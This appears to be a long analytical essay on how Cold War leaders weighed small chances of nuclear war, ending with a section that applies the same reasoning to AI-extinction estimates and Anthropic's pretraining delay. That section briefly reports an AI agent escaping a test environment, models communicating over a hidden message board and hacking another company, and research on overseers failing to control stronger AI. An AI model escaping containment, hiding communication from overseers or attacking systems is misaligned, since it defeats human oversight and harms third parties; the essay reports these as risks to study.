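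Knowing that the Soviets were afraid probably made Reagan keener to talk, but he might well have negotiated with Gorbachev anyway.

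## Whether leaders overweighted or neglected the danger

Khrushchev was the only leader in these crises who left a numerical estimate of the chance of war made during the crisis itself, in his case over Berlin. Sorensen published Kennedy's odds after Kennedy's death, and the other leaders left no numbers, only statements, orders and concessions. The table compares what each leader believed with what he gave up. The last column gives the mistake, if any, that best fits the evidence under the break-even rule.

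| Leader and decision | Believed odds | Event meant | Quality of the record | Concession | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev, Berlin, 1961 | 5% or a little less | Superpower war, probably nuclear | Good: notes from the time | Dropped his deadline, perhaps for other reasons | Too little weight in the summer, unclear by autumn |
| Kennedy, Berlin, 1961 | No reliable figure | Unclear | Weak on odds | Accepted the Wall, stopped the escorts | None clear |
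| Khrushchev, missiles to Cuba, May 1962 | None recorded | None recorded | Fragmentary notes | None | Neglect |
| Kennedy, blockade, 22 October 1962 | One in three to even, if he already thought so | War with the Soviet Union | Weak: second-hand and retrospective | Gave up the air strike, but skipped private talks | Too little weight, if he held those odds |
| Kennedy, 27 October 1962 | The same | The same | Weak on odds, good on decisions | Jupiters and the non-invasion pledge | None clear |
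| Khrushchev, 25–28 October 1962 | No figure; unlikely but possible | American attack on Cuba, leading to nuclear war | Fair: short notes from the time | Missiles in Cuba | Perhaps too little weight on the 27th |
| Mao, Zhenbao, March 1969 | None recorded | Soviet nuclear response | Weak | None | Probably neglect |
| Mao, August–October 1969 | No figure; came to think an attack imminent | Soviet nuclear attack | Fair | Border talks | Overestimated the odds |
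| Nixon, secret alert, 1969 | No figure; evidently very low | War by accident or misunderstanding | Good on orders, silent on odds | None | Probably neglect |
| Kissinger's group, 1973 | None recorded | Soviet landing in Egypt | Good | Pressed Israel afterwards | Neglected the risk of a counter-alert |
| Politburo, 1973 | No figure; very low if Soviet troops stayed at home | War with the United States | One participant's memory | Sent no troops, ignored the alert | None clear |
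| Reagan, 1983–84 | No figure | War arising from Soviet fear | Diary and memoirs | A friendlier policy | None clear |

None of these leaders clearly overweighted the chance of nuclear war. Clear evidence would be a leader giving up a great deal to reduce the risk slightly, and most of their concessions were too small to show that. The Jupiters were worth so little that Kennedy could have made the same trade whether he exaggerated the danger or ignored most of it. Khrushchev gave up more in Cuba, but he no longer valued the missiles there highly. If a nuclear war would have killed 20 million Soviet citizens, and withdrawing the missiles cut the chance of one by one percentage point, he saved 200,000 lives in expectation.

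Mao comes closest to having overweighted the danger, but he probably overestimated the odds of an attack rather than giving them too much weight, since he and his colleagues still expected one after two dates on which they had feared it passed quietly. If they believed that a nuclear attack was days away, leaving Beijing was an ordinary precaution. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the economist Nicholas Barberis calls overestimating the odds of a rare event a mistake, but he thinks it less clear that overweighting them is one. Homeowners usually pay more for insurance than their expected loss, and few people would call them foolish.

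### How people weigh a small chance of loss

Psychologists have measured overweighting with gambles for money. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is an account of how people choose between risky options. In the theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often their present situation, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They also replace the probability of each outcome with a decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts. For losses, the median estimate gave this function, where p is the probability and w(p) the weight:

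w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

| Probability of the loss | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 33.3% | 34.9% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.9 |

The weight is higher than the probability for chances below about 38 per cent and lower for chances above that. Suppose again that war would mean a loss of 1,000, and that a concession would cut the chance of war from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Under the break-even rule, the concession is worth making if it loses no more than 40, but someone who used these weights would accept a loss of up to 72, because the weight falls by 7.2 percentage points. If the chance of war were one in three, the same person would accept a loss of no more than 26 to cut it by four percentage points.

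We cannot say whether Kennedy overweighted the danger without knowing which event he was worried about. If his one in three meant the chance of any war, he would have given it about the right weight. But if he was picturing nuclear war and thought it a tenth as likely as war of any kind, he would have treated a 3.3 per cent chance as almost 9 per cent.

The formula is least reliable for the very small chances that matter most here. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fitted well between 5 and 95 per cent, but they warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. The students' choices at 1 per cent also depended on the stakes. The median student thought a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $3 for certain, one and a half times the expected loss. For a 1 per cent chance of losing $400, the equivalent was $14, three and a half times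 the expected loss. The students received $25 whatever they chose, so they never stood to lose anything, and applying their answers to a hundred million deaths is guesswork.

The students also differed from one another. Three of the 25 usually preferred the gamble even when the chance of losing was small. A crisis depends on a few unusual people, and there is no reason to expect them to behave like the median student.

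### Why people also ignore small chances

People who learn about a risk by living with it tend to give it too little weight, an attitude the psychologist Ido Erev calls "it won't happen to me". In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, he describes an experiment in which participants chose 25 times between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. The two options have the same expected loss. At first, participants split almost evenly. Once they had seen the results of five rounds, they took the gamble 65 per cent of the time.

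*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews many such experiments and concludes that people who learn from experience give rare events less weight than their probability warrants. Part of the reason is that participants who could sample as often as they liked typically stopped after 11 to 19 draws, so many of them, by chance, never saw the rare loss. When researchers made people take 50 or 100 draws, the effect shrank but did not disappear, and its causes remain in dispute. Participants could generally report fairly accurately how often the rare event had occurred, but they still chose as if it mattered less. Khrushchev may have done something similar when he told Popovic that the chance of war was 5 per cent and kept his deadline.

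Cold War leaders could learn from experience only that nuclear crises end peacefully. Erev calculates that if a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each time people take a risk, most of those who have taken it 13 times or fewer will never have seen the disaster. No leader had been through close to 13 nuclear crises, and a leader might not have survived a nuclear war to learn from it. Nixon's faith in nuclear threats came largely from one apparent success under Eisenhower. Khrushchev took comfort from the time Dulles had backed down over Syria.

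Leaders also learned about the danger from descriptions, such as Kennedy's secret briefing in 1961 and the film and war plans that alarmed Reagan in 1983. But in the experiments, people who had both a description and experience still gave rare events less weight than people who had only the description. The comparison with nuclear crises is loose, because participants played many nearly identical rounds for small sums, while each crisis was new and the stakes were enormous.

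Leaders may also underestimate how bad a very large number of deaths would be. Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists who study nuclear crises, draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic's research into "psychic numbing", the tendency to become less sensitive to suffering as the number of victims grows. Suppose that 200 million deaths feel only 50 times as bad as one million. A 1 per cent chance of 200 million deaths then feels like an expected loss of 500,000 lives instead of two million. If the same person also gives the 1 per cent chance four times its proper weight, the two errors cancel. Slovic also found that people especially dread risks they cannot control, including nuclear war, so psychological research does not support a simple prediction about whether a leader will overweight or neglect the danger.

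### Haas's test on the missile crisis

The political scientist Mark Haas (2001), in *Prospect Theory and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, tested prospect theory on the decisions of Kennedy and Khrushchev. For each major decision, he used American and Soviet evidence, much of it newly released, to reconstruct what the leaders thought they would gain or lose from each main option and how likely they thought it was to succeed. He included only what they believed before the decision. He then used game-theory models, which set out each side's possible moves in order, to work out what a leader who maximised expected value would have done.

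Prospect theory predicts that leaders will take excessive risks when they feel they are already losing and attach moderate or high probabilities to their main options. Haas found that the evidence supported this prediction for both men's most important decisions.

The prospect of loss could plausibly have made Khrushchev and Kennedy more willing to take risks over Cuba. Tversky and Kahneman's results imply that the typical student would rather face a 60 per cent chance of losing $200 than lose $100 for certain, although the gamble loses $120 on average. Khrushchev feared losing Cuba, and Kennedy had publicly warned against missiles that were then found there. Both could have seen their situation as a loss that a bold move might undo.

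But when the chance of a loss is small, prospect theory predicts caution. The median student would accept a sure loss of $8 to escape a 5 per cent chance of losing $100. By that standard, a leader would run a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war only to avoid a certain loss at least 8 per cent as bad as the war itself. Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect Theory and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, point out that studies of foreign policy often leave out probability weighting, although leaders often face unusual, low-probability events.

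Khrushchev's feeling that he was losing therefore does not explain why he kept his Berlin deadline despite a 5 per cent chance of war, since nothing about East Germany was worth millions of Soviet lives. The theory could explain his decision only if he was thinking about a more likely outcome, such as a humiliating retreat, and gave little thought to war.

The weakest part of Haas's method is its reliance on estimates of numbers the leaders never recorded. Small changes in those estimates can reverse the result. In an example with invented figures, war is a loss of 1,000 units for Kennedy and accepting the missiles is a loss of 300. If the blockade carries a 25 per cent chance of war and no other loss, its expected loss is 250 and it is the better choice. At 35 per cent, its expected loss is 350 and it is an excessive risk. The odds Kennedy was remembered as giving span more than this ten-point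 difference.

An analyst also has to decide what counted as a loss. Khrushchev told the Presidium that sending the missiles would be an "offensive policy", which suggests he hoped to gain something, but he also said that he was protecting Cuba. An analyst who already knows what each leader chose may favour figures that fit the theory. Haas's finding is reasonable evidence that both leaders took large risks to recover from a bad position, but much weaker evidence about how they weighed a small chance of nuclear war.

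### Accidents and the people who answer them

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of why nuclear powers take risks in a crisis. He imagined two climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but either can frighten the other by moving onto looser ground. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

Pauly and McDermott object that chance alone does not start a nuclear war. After an accident, somebody still has to decide how to respond, and that person may be frightened, angry or humiliated. After Major Anderson's death over Cuba, for example, Kennedy could have responded with an air strike but chose to wait.

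Pauly and McDermott also identify two habits that make leaders play down the risk of accidents. Leaders of organisations tend to overestimate both their own control over events and how united and disciplined their opponents are. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser (2025) finds the second habit on both sides of the Cuban crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev quickly had trouble commanding their forces once units moved from peacetime routines into the field, yet each believed that the other was still in control. A leader with both habits could accept that war was possible in principle and still neglect accidents, the most likely way for it to begin.

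Nixon's alert created real risks even though he was only pretending to be out of control. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two B-52s flew so close together that a classified report later called the operation unsafe. The alert also failed to fool Hanoi. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, said years later that his government had seen Nixon's big stick getting smaller as American troops went home.

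Kennedy is a counterexample, since he insisted, over Nitze's objections, on repeating his orders about the Jupiters. The evidence about emotion is also mixed. In 1973 Dobrynin warned Kissinger that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops". The next day the Politburo decided to let Nixon cool down. The anger may have been real but brief, or Dobrynin may have been using it as a threat.

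McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that overconfidence and related biases are most dangerous in leaders who rule personally, because they choose advisers for loyalty and seldom hear that they are wrong. She cites simulated war games in which overconfident players were more likely to attack. She also discusses the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own plans to go more smoothly than similar plans have in the past.

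Khrushchev's plan for Cuba fits her argument well, since his officers' doubts that palm trees could hide the missiles seem never to have reached him. But Nixon led a democracy, and his commanders did not know what his 1969 alert was for. In 1973 the other members of the Politburo quietly dropped Brezhnev's more dangerous ideas, while nobody at Kissinger's meeting stopped the American alert that year. Whether someone in the room was able and willing to object seems to have mattered more in these cases than whether the country was a democracy.

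McDermott also describes an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous that may help to explain how leaders estimated the odds. Participants thought that a nuclear war following a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. The first cannot be more likely, because it is only one way for the second to happen, but a detailed story makes an event easier to believe in. On 18 October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers talked through a story like this, in which an air strike on Cuba led to the seizure of Berlin and then to a nuclear exchange. It may have raised his estimate of the danger. Nobody described to him a scenario involving a Soviet submarine captain with a nuclear torpedo, so that danger did not affect his estimate.

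### Does one pattern fit every crisis?

Leaders may neglect the danger while planning a gamble, give it heavy weight once it becomes vivid, and then gradually forget it. Khrushchev's behaviour in 1962 fits the first two stages. He sent the missiles without any recorded discussion of war, and five months later he was removing them in a hurry. But on 27 October, when the danger was as high as it had ever been, he demanded more in return for removing them.

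The other crises fit less neatly:

- **Berlin, 1961:** Khrushchev did think about war while planning his gamble and put a number on it, so he did not treat the chance as zero. He and Kennedy became more careful when their tanks faced each other in October. Within a year Khrushchev was taking a bigger risk in Cuba, which looks like forgetting.
- **China, 1969:** Mao seems to have attacked at Zhenbao with little thought of a nuclear response, and by October he was fleeing Beijing. His later fear owed as much to misreading Soviet signals as to any vivid new danger.
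- **The secret alert, 1969:** Nixon ignored the small risk of an accident. The danger never became vivid to him, so his case cannot test the rest of the pattern.
- **The Middle East, 1973:** Kissinger encouraged Israel without much regard for the Soviet reaction. When Brezhnev's threat arrived, he and his colleagues took a new risk by ordering an alert. The Politburo became more cautious.
- **Able Archer, 1983:** No American leader was planning a gamble. Reagan's concern grew because of a film, a briefing and reports of Soviet fear, and he kept working for arms reductions for years.

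Of the three stages, neglect of the danger during planning is the most common. This is partly because historians study crises, and a leader who considers the danger and abandons a plan usually does not cause one. Once the danger was vivid, Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962 and Mao in 1969 gave it heavy weight, but Kissinger's group in 1973 did not.

The evidence that leaders forgot the danger is the weakest. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which suggests that the fear lasted. It may fade mainly when new people take over. Brezhnev and Kosygin, who were careful in 1973, had both been in the Presidium during the Cuban crisis, while nobody at Kissinger's meeting had belonged to the ExComm. Two groups in one crisis are far too few to establish this. McDermott similarly worries that images of Hiroshima restrain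 people less as fewer of them remember it firsthand.

Erev's experiments are another reason to doubt that the memory of a disaster fades steadily. After a rare loss, participants were least cautious about three rounds later and most cautious 11 to 16 rounds later, though nobody knows how a round in a laboratory compares with a year in office.

### The case that leaders weighed the odds sensibly

A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour is that the danger changed. If war was very unlikely in May 1962 and much more likely in October, Khrushchev should have worried more in October. A leader may also accept a risk at the start because he expects he can back out, as Kennedy could by trading the Jupiters. Brezhnev could bluff knowing that his colleagues would not let him send troops.

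The concessions also fit this view. When the danger was high, Kennedy and Khrushchev gave up things that mattered little compared with a nuclear war. When the Politburo thought the Americans would not attack, it did not mobilise. Leaders refused to give up what they valued most, such as West Berlin. A sensible person applying the break-even rule could have made nearly all the same choices.

The view is hardest to defend for decisions that leaders made without asking obvious questions. Even if Khrushchev saw only a one in 10,000 chance that the Cuban operation would end in a nuclear war killing 200 million people, the expected loss was 20,000 lives. That was more than enough to justify sending a competent officer to check whether the trees could hide the missiles, and listening to the report. Kissinger's group could have spent a few minutes discussing the risk of a counter-alert, and Nixon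 could have waited for the High Heels exercise to end.

These failures to look for information are better evidence of neglect than the gambles themselves. A gamble may be reasonable if the possible gain is large enough, but it is much harder to justify not checking a risk when checking takes an afternoon. People may have raised some of these questions without anyone recording them, especially in the Presidium. That would not explain the cases of the palm trees and High Heels, where people did raise the problem.

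Leaders mostly weighed the danger of nuclear war sensibly once they felt threatened, but often failed to do so in their preparations. Snyder argues that leaders avoid painful trade-offs by persuading themselves that the firm course is also the safest, which may explain some of the difference. As long as Khrushchev believed the missiles in Cuba would stay hidden, he did not have to choose between defending Cuba and keeping the peace.

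### What American officials did with numbers in 2022

In autumn 2022 American officials faced a similar decision and did put numbers on the risk. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and was losing ground, and the officials feared that President Vladimir Putin would use a tactical nuclear weapon to stop the retreat. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that American intelligence raised its estimate of the chance that he would from about 5 or 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

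David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the CIA's 50 per cent applied only to a scenario in which Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines and seemed about to retake Crimea. If the chance of such a breakthrough was one in five, to use an invented figure, and Putin would not have used a nuclear weapon otherwise, the overall chance was 10 per cent. Much of the gap between 5 and 50 per cent could then exist because the higher figure assumes a breakthrough. Thompson's fifty-fifty estimate over Berlin in 1961 is hard to interpret for much the same reason.

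The estimates were also for the use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, not for a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States. If one such use in ten would have led to a full exchange, the chance of a full exchange was 0.5 to 5 per cent. President Joe Biden seems to have thought escalation was more likely than that. He said that October that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban crisis, and he doubted that anyone could use a tactical nuclear weapon without causing it.

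The Biden administration did not neglect the danger. Officials warned Moscow in public and in private of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons, and the director of the CIA met his Russian counterpart in November 2022. The administration also withheld the long-range missiles Ukraine wanted, but it kept supplying other weapons and did not publicly press Ukraine to stop its advance.

It is hard to say whether that was enough weight for a 50 per cent chance. On Tversky and Kahneman's function, 50 per cent counts as 45 and 5 per cent counts as 11, so someone who weighed odds like the students they tested would react only four times as strongly to a danger ten times as likely. Biden's advisers may have reacted too little to the higher estimate for that reason. They also had a good argument for not giving way, that rewarding a nuclear threat would invite more. Their behaviour fits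 both explanations, just as Kennedy's trade fits several views of how he weighed the odds.

McDermott, Pauly and Slovic wrote in "Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinksmanship", published in *Foreign Affairs*, that nobody could assess the odds of Russian nuclear use precisely, but that "uncertainty and imprecision are not the same as ignorance". They thought the risk was high enough that Western governments had to plan their response in advance. Governments could do that without deciding whether the chance was 5 or 50 per cent, because preparing was worthwhile at either figure. They needed a closer estimate to decide how hard to press Ukraine to halt, since a concession that was too large at 5 per cent might have been worth making at 50.

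## What the record says about accepting small risks of AI disaster

AI companies face a choice like Kennedy's over the missiles in Turkey. They can give up time, money or a lead over rivals to lower the chance of a disaster in which AI systems escape human control or help someone commit mass murder. Several people in the industry have publicly estimated that chance in advance, so hindsight doesn't affect their estimates as it does Kennedy's and Bundy's.

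### The odds and what they refer to

The best-known estimates describe different events over different periods:

- Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on making AI do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).
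- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. He named no period.
- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on AI, has put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives both figures. When Hinton stated his in late 2024, he was speaking of the next thirty years.
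- Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Amodei had been asked for his "p(doom)", industry shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity, but his answer covers much more than extinction. His 25 per cent would match Hubinger's 10 per cent if four in ten of the bad outcomes he had in mind were extinctions. Christiano's "meaningful risk" is vague in the same way as the "serious possibility" that Kent's colleagues read as anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Time spans also change as people repeat the figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words correctly but then describes them as odds for 2030, which shortens his time span from a decade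 to about four years.

Larger groups have given lower figures. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 0.38 per cent. Those answers came before the present generation of models, and many of the participants may have changed their minds since. A newer survey, which Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but their odds of disaster can't be inferred from that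 preference.

Hubinger's 10 per cent, spread evenly over ten years, is slightly more than 1 per cent a year, about the same as Hellman's estimate for full-scale nuclear war. But a war that killed 200 million people would have left most of humanity alive, whereas Hubinger means the death of all eight billion. A 10 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of at least 800 million lives.

### How much risk would anyone accept?

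The clearest statement of an acceptable risk of ending the world comes from the wartime atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion could set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this could not happen. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, told the writer Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

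Compton gave his figure after the fact, and Bethe maintained that there was never a real chance. But the physicists did check. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, even under pessimistic assumptions. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

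In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT proposed that AI companies do a similar calculation to find the "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. The researchers modelled a weaker overseer watching a stronger AI and found that oversight often failed when the gap was large. The demand is reasonable, but the method is less reliable than the comparison suggests. Bethe could use physics he already understood to compute how fast hot nitrogen radiates energy. Tegmark's result depends on how well games between present-day models represent a future superintelligence, which we have no equation to calculate.

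Hubinger's estimate is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But "very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and a company that has not decided which it means cannot say when it has to stop.

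### What a costly delay would buy

Bundy's argument that a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war was far too high is even stronger when the risk is extinction. But leaders in a nuclear crisis usually had only prestige, an alliance or a set of old missiles to weigh against the risk, whereas AI could bring large benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He makes this claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that began his campaign for slower development.

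The break-even rule can take account of this. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay then loses 30 million lives, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.375 percentage points. (Counting the generations who would never be born would bring that figure down a long way.)

Someone who agrees with Hubinger should accept a year of safety work, since it would need to remove less than a twenty-fifth of the danger to be worthwhile. The median superforecaster of 2022 should refuse, or come close to refusing, because the year would have to remove almost all of the risk. The dispute about the odds therefore affects which policy to choose. Bundy and Kennedy also disagreed about the odds, but giving up the Jupiters was worthwhile on either man's figures.

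AI developers also create the danger they are trying to reduce. Khrushchev did the same when he set a deadline over Berlin and sent missiles to Cuba, but once a crisis had begun, each leader needed his opponent's help to end it. An AI company can lower its own contribution to the danger by not training a model. It also stands to make a great deal of money by training one, while people with no say share the risk. Kennedy would have been wrong to weigh losing office against other people's lives, and a company would be wrong to weigh its share price against them.

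Companies reply that if they stop, others will go on. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the American government to help develop the means to slow everyone. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley gave the example of a company that sees an 80 per cent chance that things go right if it leads and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. By that company's estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

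Dearnaley's reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but every company has a motive to believe them. A company that thinks the world is safer when it is ahead never has to choose between safety and winning. The leaders Snyder described held similarly convenient beliefs.

### A gamble that continues

The risk from the Cuban crisis stopped growing when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, but AI companies finish one model and start the next. Modest risks add up over successive models, as they do over repeated crises. If each of six generations of models had a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster, the combined risk would be nearly 6 per cent.

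That calculation probably understates the problem, because each generation is more capable than the last. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at half a per cent and doubles with each generation. The combined risk over six generations is then about 28 per cent, and almost half of it comes from the final model. The combined risk from the first three is only 3.5 per cent, so a company would most likely release all three safely and learn almost nothing about the sixth.

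There are also reasons to expect the risk to fall. Safety methods may improve, perhaps with help from AI systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Kennedy and Khrushchev did become more careful as the danger grew, but they had visible evidence of it, including photographs, ships and a dead pilot. Pichai's argument depends on people noticing that the risk has risen, and hardly anyone in Washington noticed the increased risk of nuclear war in 1983.

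A fixed yearly rate, which Hellman uses for nuclear war, is a poor model of the risk from AI, because most of the danger might end for good if companies learn to control superintelligent systems. Sixty years of deterrence never did the same for nuclear war. Time spent on safety research could therefore be worth far more than a safe year in a nuclear standoff.

### Safe outcomes and unseen dangers

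People who repeatedly face a risk without harm tend to give it too little weight, and nobody can have experienced extinction. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, mocks what its author takes to be Amodei's strategy, relying on humanity's "history of pulling through seemingly at the last minute". This caricatures Amodei, who has just delayed his own product, but it describes a real mistake, because humanity would have the same history of pulling through whether it had been careful or lucky.

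AI developers do have one advantage over historians of submarine B-59, who cannot repeat the night of 27 October. A company can put a model back into the same test a thousand times and change one condition at a time. An AI failure can also hurt few people and still lead to a pause, which makes it a far less harmful warning than any Kennedy could have had. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost".

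Warnings help only if someone sees them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. No estimate made before people learned of the message board accounted for it, and the same was true of the nuclear torpedoes near Cuba.

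Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that a driver who cannot see the edge should stop, and that Amodei wants only to slow down a little. The comparison suits a danger whose location is unknown, but it leaves out rival developers and the sick people whom faster progress might save. Stopping would also end one way of finding the edge, because developers learn some of what they know about AI risk by building and testing models.

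Decision-makers who suspect that they are missing important facts should usually treat a small risk as larger than their best guess. Missing facts can also make a situation safer than it looks. During the Cuban missile crisis, nobody in Washington knew about Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. But a small estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If the estimate is 1 per cent and the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent.

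### The case against acting on such numbers

Shendruk objects that "10 per cent" sounds scientific although no data support it. People estimating the chance of nuclear war could at least draw on earlier crises, known arsenals and the United States' use of two atomic bombs in war. No AI system has come close to killing everyone, so Hubinger's number is a personal degree of belief. AI estimates also cluster around 10 and 20 per cent, as Scouras noticed that guesses about nuclear war did. In both cases the numbers may mean little more than "worryingly likely".

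That is a strong reason not to take 10 per cent literally, but it does little to justify doing nothing. A government or company that carries on as before also relies on an estimate that the risk is too low to matter. Even if Hubinger's figure is a thousand times too high, the chance is one in 10,000, more than thirty times Compton's limit. Caution would be worthless only if the feared event were impossible or nearly so. The objection is more damaging to expensive measures, because nobody can use such a number to show that a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.375 percentage points rather than 0.1.

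Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Present harms deserve attention whatever the odds of extinction, but they do not make extinction less likely. Her suspicion about motives deserves more weight. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and a company may gain from seeming to hold an almost magical technology. Hubinger was responding to a warning from Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people expressed the same fear privately. Coxon has less reason to promote the company now that he has left,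 though his account of private conversations is second-hand.

Other critics stress that delay is expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that companies recover much of the huge cost of training a model in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay leaves less time to recover it. His argument applies best to a finished model held back from release. A company that delays training has not yet spent most of the money, although it still falls behind if its rivals keep going.

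### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's security against theft by outsiders and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. No incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

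Dangerous capabilities may be delayed by much less. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they arrive a median of only two to three days later, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can make up most of the time.

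Suppose that a year's delay would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A delay of two and a half days would then save about 550,000 lives in expectation, while about 205,000 would be lost because cures would arrive later. That delay passes the test, and a longer one would too, because both numbers grow with the length of the delay.

The rivals are a bigger problem. On Dearnaley's numbers, disaster is 20 percentage points more likely if another company leads. The delay's gain of 550,000 lives would be outweighed if the six weeks raised the chance of another company leading by more than about one in 3,000. Losing six weeks of a lead of a few months could easily raise it that much. Anyone who believes Anthropic is much safer than its competitors, as its leaders presumably do, would therefore find the delay hard to defend if they judged it only by the days it adds.

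Amodei has a better defence, because he wanted the time for particular work. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects that include alignment. If the work lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives in expectation, and the delay would be justified unless it raised the chance of a rival leading by more than half a percentage point. The most important question is whether the security and alignment are good enough in January. If they are not, the same reasoning that justified a six-week delay would justify a longer one.

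*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the delay. Investors may have expected the delay to be harmless, or welcomed a safer product. Either way, a delay that costs the company so little is worthwhile even if it reduces risk only a tiny amount, and we can learn little from it about what Anthropic would give up if safety became expensive.

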